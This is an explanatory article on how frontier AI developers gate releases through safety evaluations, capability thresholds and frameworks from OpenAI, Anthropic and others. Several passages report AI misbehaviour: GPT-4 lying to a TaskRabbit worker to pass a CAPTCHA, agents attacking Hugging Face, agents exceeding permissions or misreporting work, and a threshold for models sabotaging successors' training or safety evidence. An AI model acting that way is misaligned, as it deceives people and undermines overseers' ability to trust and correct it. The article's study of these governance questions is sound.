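# Safety evaluations as a condition for releasing advanced AI: what counts as enough, and who decides

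## What a release gate is

A release gate is a rule that bars an AI model, or one of its capabilities, from a further stage of use until someone has judged that a stated safety condition holds. Companies that build large AI models test them before opening them to the public, and since 2019 some have said that they will hold a model back in this way until they know more about its dangers. Most of the argument over gates concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. For example, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards.

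### The parts of a gate

A complete gate has five parts: what the developer holds back, the stage it is held back from, the condition for entering that stage, who decides whether the condition is met, and what happens if it is not.

Suppose a company has trained a model with a strong command of chemistry. It adopts a rule that paying customers will not get the model until five outside chemists have spent three weeks trying to extract a workable nerve agent recipe from it, and all five have failed. The chemists test the finished version with its filters on, and the company's head of safety decides whether it has passed. If any chemist succeeds, only the company's own staff can use the model until engineers have rebuilt the filters and the chemists have repeated the full test.

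All five parts are there, and an outsider with access to the records could tell whether the company kept its rule. The rule may still be a bad one: three weeks may be too short, nerve agents are not the only danger, and the head of safety may report to an executive who has already promised customers a release date. But the rule is specific enough that critics can say exactly what they think is wrong with it. The company could also easily make the rule ineffective without changing a word of its press release, by cutting the three weeks to an afternoon or giving the chemists a version with stricter filters than customers will get.

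### What "appropriate" leaves blank

Now suppose the company announces only that it will release the model "after appropriate safety evaluations". This identifies the model and the stage, release, and implies that release will wait for the evaluations. It doesn't specify which tests will be run, on which version of the model, what result counts as passing, or who will judge that result.

The term "safety evaluation" can refer to tests for many different risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with GPT-4 in March 2023, covers twelve areas of risk, including invented facts, hateful content, weapons, cyberattacks and effects on employment. A developer that had tested only for hateful content could truthfully report a safety evaluation, but a reader worried about weapons would learn nothing from it.

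The version tested matters because developers keep changing a model while others test it. Testers often work on a checkpoint, a version saved during training. Before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, to test whether the model could copy itself to new servers and gather money and other resources on its own. ARC received several early versions but could not train them further for the task. It never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to the weaknesses ARC had found, such as a longer working memory for text. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that judging these abilities reliably would require ARC to test the final version and do its own extra training, but it released GPT-4 before that work was done.

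The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether they had released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests. Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI all said yes, but one of them added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. Tests that depend on human experts are not automated, so that company's "yes" presumably does not cover them.

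A developer who doesn't specify a passing score or finding in advance can decide what counts as a pass after seeing the model's results. This can happen without dishonesty, because a disappointing result looks more tolerable when a launch is close. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' published safety rules sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

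That last item is the fourth blank, the judge. After news in September 2026 that OpenAI had halted the release of a new model, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the decision. He also said, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that outsiders need a way to determine how a company reaches such decisions, and that these choices should not depend on its voluntary process alone. OpenAI's November account says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because of the word "may", it is unclear which decisions get this scrutiny.

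### Staged releases, pauses and monitoring

Developers also slow or supervise a model's spread by means that are not gates, though announcements tend to run them together.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the text generator GPT-2, describes staged release as the gradual release of a family of models, so that people can assess each one and discuss its effects before the next arrives. A staged release has no gate if it simply follows a schedule, such as publishing the next size in three months. It has a gate if a bad finding would stop the next release, as when a developer will publish the next size only if its detector catches 95% of the model's output.

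A pause stops work, while a gate blocks a model from entering a stage. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If a delay simply ends on a set date, nobody has to show anything when work resumes. A pause becomes a gate once the developer states what must be true before work can restart and who will confirm it.

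Monitoring begins after a model has entered a stage, so it can catch problems the gate missed but cannot keep the model out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks that, during limited use by the company's own staff, failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and let users see and control more of what the model was doing. It then restored limited access. Monitoring supplied the evidence for a better gate, but only after some failures had occurred inside the company.

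### Where a gate can stand

A model passes through several stages, and a developer can put a gate before any of them, not just before public release. OpenAI now distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says that a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next.

The earliest possible gate comes before or during training. A model in training may already act on computers, so its developer has to worry about what it can reach. OpenAI drew this lesson from an incident in July 2026 in which its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It now says it should not rely only on sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off computing environment. On 30 November its leaders went further and proposed a gate on development itself, in which developers across the industry would demonstrate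 sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, A News reports. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce it and what part governments would play.

The next stage is internal use, when a developer's own staff and systems use the model for practical work. Outsiders see little of this stage, and a gate that applies only to the public launch does not cover it. The developer may then give selected users restricted access before general release to anyone who signs up or pays.

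A gate can also apply to a new tool or feature for a model that is already out. Tools can change what a model can do even if the model itself stays the same. One of OpenAI's outside testers connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search, a check on whether suppliers sell a given compound, and a planner for chemical synthesis. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the tester used these tools to find alternative compounds that anyone could try to buy. The system card warns that the same steps could lead to alternatives to dangerous compounds. The card doesn't cover image capabilities or custom training by customers, so launching either one later would have required separate tests.

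### The evidence that a judge weighs

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including what it could do for someone trying to cause harm. A weak score means little unless the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability through tools, prompts, extra training and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first set of rules on catastrophic risk, promised to test a "worst known case", including versions of a model that OpenAI had trained for the misuse being tested and left without safeguards. The result determines how much protection the model needs. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it therefore required stronger safeguards.

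Whether those safeguards work has to be tested separately. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, software that detects misuse, or limits on who gets access. The Preparedness Framework had OpenAI run the same evaluations on a model before and after adding safeguards. The GPT-4 card makes a similar comparison between an early version with only minimal protections and the launch version. OpenAI judged the launch version much safer in most cases, but called its protections "limited" and in some cases "brittle".

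Neither sort of test shows how the model itself will behave on an ordinary task for an innocent user. An agent might exceed its permissions to finish a job, or report work it never did, and a filter against malicious customers would not catch either. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that an agent should do only what its user has authorised and should tell the user what it actually did. OpenAI also evaluates how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Barez's caution matters most here, because tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and training a model to do better on the test that exposed a fault may not fix the cause.

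ARC's work on GPT-4 shows that a test of ability can also produce evidence about behaviour. ARC ran the model in a simple program that let it execute code and hand tasks to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at replicating on its own, which is a result about ability. During the work, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it was a person with a vision impairment. OpenAI warns that it hand-picked the examples in the model's system card, so this one can't be used to estimate how often the model would lie.

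The public learns of such evidence mostly through system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models on capabilities, tests and safeguards. GPT-4's card names the versions that OpenAI compared, describes the work of more than 50 outside experts, and gives some measurements, such as the launch version's 19-percentage-point lead over the latest GPT-3.5 model in avoiding false statements about the world. It also notes gaps, including a pool of experts drawn largely from English-speaking Western countries. Such a card lets readers check parts of a release decision, but it does not bind the developer, who could publish a thorough card for a model that never had to pass a release gate.

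### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. It released a much smaller version instead, then a larger one in May, and shared the biggest versions with selected partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the intervals between releases gave time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

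It was clear what was being gated and at which stage, and OpenAI was the judge. The condition for release was much looser. OpenAI listed factors it had weighed for the May release, including ease of use, demand for beneficial purposes, signs of misuse and the chance that others would soon build an equivalent, but it set no pass mark. After nine months it published the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports no strong evidence of misuse so far, alongside a finding by outside researchers that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Readers in a survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the medium-sized model. OpenAI counted the small difference between the two largest models in favour of release, but the difference between the full and medium-sized models was more than four times as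 large. Because no condition had been written down in advance, OpenAI could choose which comparison to use.

With GPT-4, the emphasis moved to time spent. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launching it. This allowed for real work, and the company credits it with making the model safer. However, the six months show how much effort OpenAI made without establishing what result would have delayed the release further.

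Governments then began to obtain voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven American companies made commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more companies joined in September. The White House published the text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under it, companies would put major new public releases through internal and external red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws by attacking it) and publish reports on the results. The testing would cover subjects including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. The commitments apply only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, and they set no passing result and no consequence for failure. A company could therefore run every test, publish alarming results and still release the model without breaking its word.

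That December, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

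This promise finally set a consequence, and it applied to development as well as release. The companies kept control of most of the other parts. Each would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assess for itself whether the remaining risk fell below them. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. The signatories also undertook to publish their rules. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests frontier models.

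## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories committed to publishing rules known as safety frameworks. In most of these frameworks, the developer promises to keep a model out of some stage of use if the model reaches a capability threshold (a described level of dangerous ability) and the required safeguards are not in place. The developer sets the thresholds and safeguards in advance and tests each new model against the thresholds.

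Such a rule is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. A developer who doubts that a model will ever help an amateur make a pathogen gives up little by promising to add filters if one does. The rule also doesn't require developers to add safeguards to weak models that don't need them. But the capability threshold has to be concrete enough to test, and the required safeguards have to be strong enough to matter. The company that drafts both also wants to sell the model.

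### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

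Each domain has two thresholds, High and Critical. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which roughly means making familiar kinds of attack easier. Critical capabilities bring a real chance of "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent".

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with a basic technical background, that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021, so repeating a textbook doesn't make a model High. A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the "full engineering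 and/or synthesis cycle" of a biological threat without human help.

A model rated High in cybersecurity "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. A model rated Critical can, without human help, "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical, up from High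 for its predecessor.

For self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company develop a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks) and the company sustains that pace for several months.

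OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must protect the model with security controls during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. For self-improvement, the specific guidelines at High include only security controls. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three domains, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

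"Specified" sets a weak requirement because, read literally, that halt ends once OpenAI has written down its Critical standard. A separate passage does require adequate safeguards during development, but in April 2025 the company had neither a Critical standard nor a Critical model, and it expected to update the framework before it had either. OpenAI was still rewriting its rules in August 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was near the Critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating in a post that linked to its announcement of the 2025 framework. The same post set out the safeguards that a Critical model needed, although the point of a threshold is to settle those safeguards beforehand.

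A company can also drop a threat from its framework, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion needs society-wide remedies and doesn't fit the definition of severe harm. The critic thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and recalled that the first framework had a Critical level for persuasion, describing content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI has since included risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. However, when it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

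### Anthropic's CB-1, CB-2 and research thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has four thresholds. Two of them, called CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's system cards, concern chemical and biological weapons.

CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". This threshold is close to OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry.

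CB-2 covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now stands in the way of developing them. Anthropic asks whether the model would let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The comparison is with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, in which the team would need such a specialist.

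OpenAI's Critical level for biology sounds similar to Anthropic's threshold, but it describes a model that lets a leading virologist build something she previously couldn't, whereas Anthropic's describes one that lets a team succeed without such an expert. One model might do both, but a test designed for one ability could easily miss the other.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings concerns sabotage by the model. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has wide access to sensitive assets and enough skill at subterfuge to raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its safety. OpenAI has no equivalent threshold, but it studies abilities such as long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as "research categories",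 which can affect the safeguards that a High or Critical model needs.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Two such years compound to 81-fold growth, so a doubled pace means growing 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

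In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing of 10 November, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two judgments are compatible because the definition lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress.

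Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. It also promises to publish reports on this work and have at least one outside expert review them. None of these commitments is a condition for releasing a model.

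For each capability threshold, Anthropic's policy now sets out a plan that the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. For the CB-1 threshold, for example, the company will keep protections at least as strong as its current filters, vetting of trusted users and security controls. The industry recommendation is that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation for CB-1 but does not promise to follow the recommendations in general.

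### Five frameworks compared

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's, the broadest of the three, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. Meta's attaches the bluntest consequences to crossing a threshold. xAI's sets numerical limits on what the model does with its safeguards on, whereas the other companies assess what a model could do. The table covers version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's, and the 2025 texts of the other three, which the companies may have since revised.

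| Company and version | Domains | Thresholds | What crossing one forbids, and at which stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical in each domain | High: deployment without sufficient safeguards. Critical: further development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons; one threshold in each other domain | No unconditional ban. Automated research: delay to development and deployment if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match |
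| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Critical capability levels | General release until a company body accepts the safety case; for AI research, large-scale internal use as well |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | High: significant help towards a catastrophe. Critical: the model uniquely enables one | High: release. Critical: further development. Both hold until safeguards lower the risk |
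| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions; lies in fewer than half the cases of an honesty test | Deployment of a system that exceeds these limits |

The companies in the table use the word "Critical" differently. A Critical classification stops development at Meta and, under certain conditions, at OpenAI, while Google DeepMind uses the word in its name for every threshold. A reader who learns that a model is "below Critical" therefore needs to know which company's framework is being used.

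### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

After testing a model, a developer may conclude that the model has reached a threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. If the evidence is inconclusive, someone has to decide whether the safeguards apply anyway.

Because elicitation techniques keep improving, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. A developer therefore needs a separate argument to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold. Anthropic made this requirement explicit in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

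That case is easy to make for a weak model. If it can't troubleshoot a simple laboratory procedure, it won't guide a novice through a long and difficult one. Stronger models pass the simple tests, which leaves open whether a novice with the model's help would succeed in a real laboratory. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among the slower and more expensive investigations it may turn to at this point, but by then the model is otherwise ready for release.

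Suppose evaluators estimate a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold for dangerous biological capabilities. A framework that requires extra safeguards only after a crossing is proved would let the company release the model with ordinary protections, while one that requires them until a crossing is ruled out would make the company add filters. Unneeded filters will annoy some honest biologists and cost money to run, but missing filters could contribute to thousands of deaths. Because that harm is so much greater, a 30% chance is ample reason to add the filters.

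Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards against misuse and theft designed for models that cross the threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology, though it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The companies released all three models, but the precaution changed the terms of release.

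At the Critical level, the same doubt matters during development too. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Under a rule that required proof, OpenAI would have treated Astra as an ordinary High model for those 25 days, while its developers were still working with it.

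Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold does not always trigger the full consequences, though. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the main dangers from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic instead published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was a precaution of sorts because it addresses many of the same issues.

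The current policy reverses the burden of proof for automated research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if it determines that one of the two conditions holds, and it calls a model "highly capable" only if it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic admits it is uncertain about Mythos 5.2, so under this wording the model counts as below the threshold.

### How companies can lower their own bar

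OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

There is a sensible argument for this clause. If another company releases a free model that will guide anyone through making a known pathogen, OpenAI's filters would stop only the attackers who don't think to use that model, while still hindering legitimate researchers. Removing some of the filters might then add very little danger.

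The limits on OpenAI's ability to adjust its safety requirements in response to a rival are weaker than they look. OpenAI itself judges whether an adjustment would raise the overall risk, and its safeguards need only be slightly stronger than the rival's, even if the rival has almost none. Competitors can also influence the decision without a formal adjustment, because OpenAI's internal safety group routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to tell the public only about formal adjustments.

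The phrase "sufficiently minimize" also leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI presented its revision as strengthening what those words require in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch agreed that the new structure was better and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But ailabwatch objected that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without that standard, a company could choose its level of confidence after seeing the evidence and would have little need for a clause about rivals.

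Anthropic went further and removed the promise itself in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable, whatever anyone else did. Version 3.0 also introduced the split between company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic (2026) said it based the rewrite on more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

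Anthropic's main reason, given in its current policy, is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make.

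The remaining pledge depends on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such arguments, Anthropic will delay until it has matched or exceeded them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has two competitors at that level, one careful and one reckless, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. The policy therefore binds the company least in a close race against a careless rival, when the commercial pressure to skimp on safety is also strongest.

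If Anthropic goes ahead largely because others would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. These self-imposed duties make the choice more visible, but the company can still go ahead.

Anthropic's argument is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's unguarded model already helps terrorists, Anthropic's abstention protects few people. But a rival's recklessness doesn't make Anthropic's own model less likely to sabotage the company's systems, or less damaging if a government steals it. All developers can also make the same argument at once, each citing the others as its reason to continue. Bengio responded to the Seoul promises by saying that regulation would have to accompany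 them. His point applies with more force here, since a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic partly agrees, as it thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged their safety arguments.

A company can also move a threshold by redefining it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of the revisions changed what counts as automated research. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace of progress level. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and it sees no reason to expect that while the two effects cancel out. This is reasonable, and the company publishes a log of its changes, but a model might no longer cross a threshold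 that it would arguably have crossed in June.

Although Anthropic dropped the pledge, it says it remains free to pause in any circumstances. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The 2025 policy would have obliged Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, whereas the current policy leaves that decision to the company in most circumstances.

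The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards so that companies don't fall behind for taking more precautions. According to InfoCom, OpenAI had accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. OpenAI suggests basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it can monitor its models, which OpenAI finds harder as the models become more capable.

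A threshold based on perplexity scores would cover general ability, so nobody would have to predict which weapon or crime a model might assist. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

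## When capability testing is complete

A developer that treats a model as below a capability threshold is claiming that the model can't do something. One success can prove that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have set the model up badly, stopped too early or tested a weaker version than the one customers will get.

Testers can justifiably say "the model cannot do this" once they have specified the harm they are worried about, set tasks hard enough that a strong model could fail them, tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, tested the version the developer will release, and allowed enough runs and time. A test that falls short on one of these can still be useful, but it supports only a narrower claim, such as "the model failed these tasks, with these tools, in ten attempts".

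### The attacker and the target

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they would use the AI model, and what obstacles they would face. Evaluators need one to turn a test score into a claim about danger.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. A model has to chain together 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

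In the simulation The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones. Passing the simulation doesn't show that a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which concerns hardened targets, though a model that keeps failing for lack of skill is very unlikely to reach it.

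A failed test also needs careful interpretation. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on operational technology (the computer systems that control physical equipment). It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said more generally in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings tested.

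### Tasks that a strong model can still fail

A test is saturated when the best models complete nearly all of it. It can then no longer show that those models lack an ability.

METR tries to avoid this by measuring how long a task a model can handle. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

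P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 1 and a model has a horizon of 12 hours. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks, but it would also have a 10% chance on tasks of 108 hours. The horizon is a midpoint, so a developer can't treat it as the longest task the model could ever finish.

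The test is weakest on long tasks. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By February, METR called even this enlarged set "now nearly saturated". Since May, it has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

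AISI has the same difficulty with its set of shorter cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which takes a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Longer tasks are slow and costly to build, because timing experts on a two-week task means paying several of them for two weeks each. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research "are getting harder to measure".

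### Getting the model's best work

Elicitation can change a test result. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes). This lets AISI compare models over time, but AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time.

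AISI allows 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might get further. A developer that uses such a test to claim its model lacks a capability should show that more tokens had stopped helping, or that the attackers it has in mind couldn't afford more.

Refusals can also hide an ability, so developers test versions of a model with less safety training. Anthropic did this when it measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, presumably for the same reason.

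The software around a model also affects its test results, because it supplies the tools and manages the work. METR first tries a new model on a small practice set, chooses suitable software and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Keeping the sets apart stops the testers from tuning their setup to the tasks that count.

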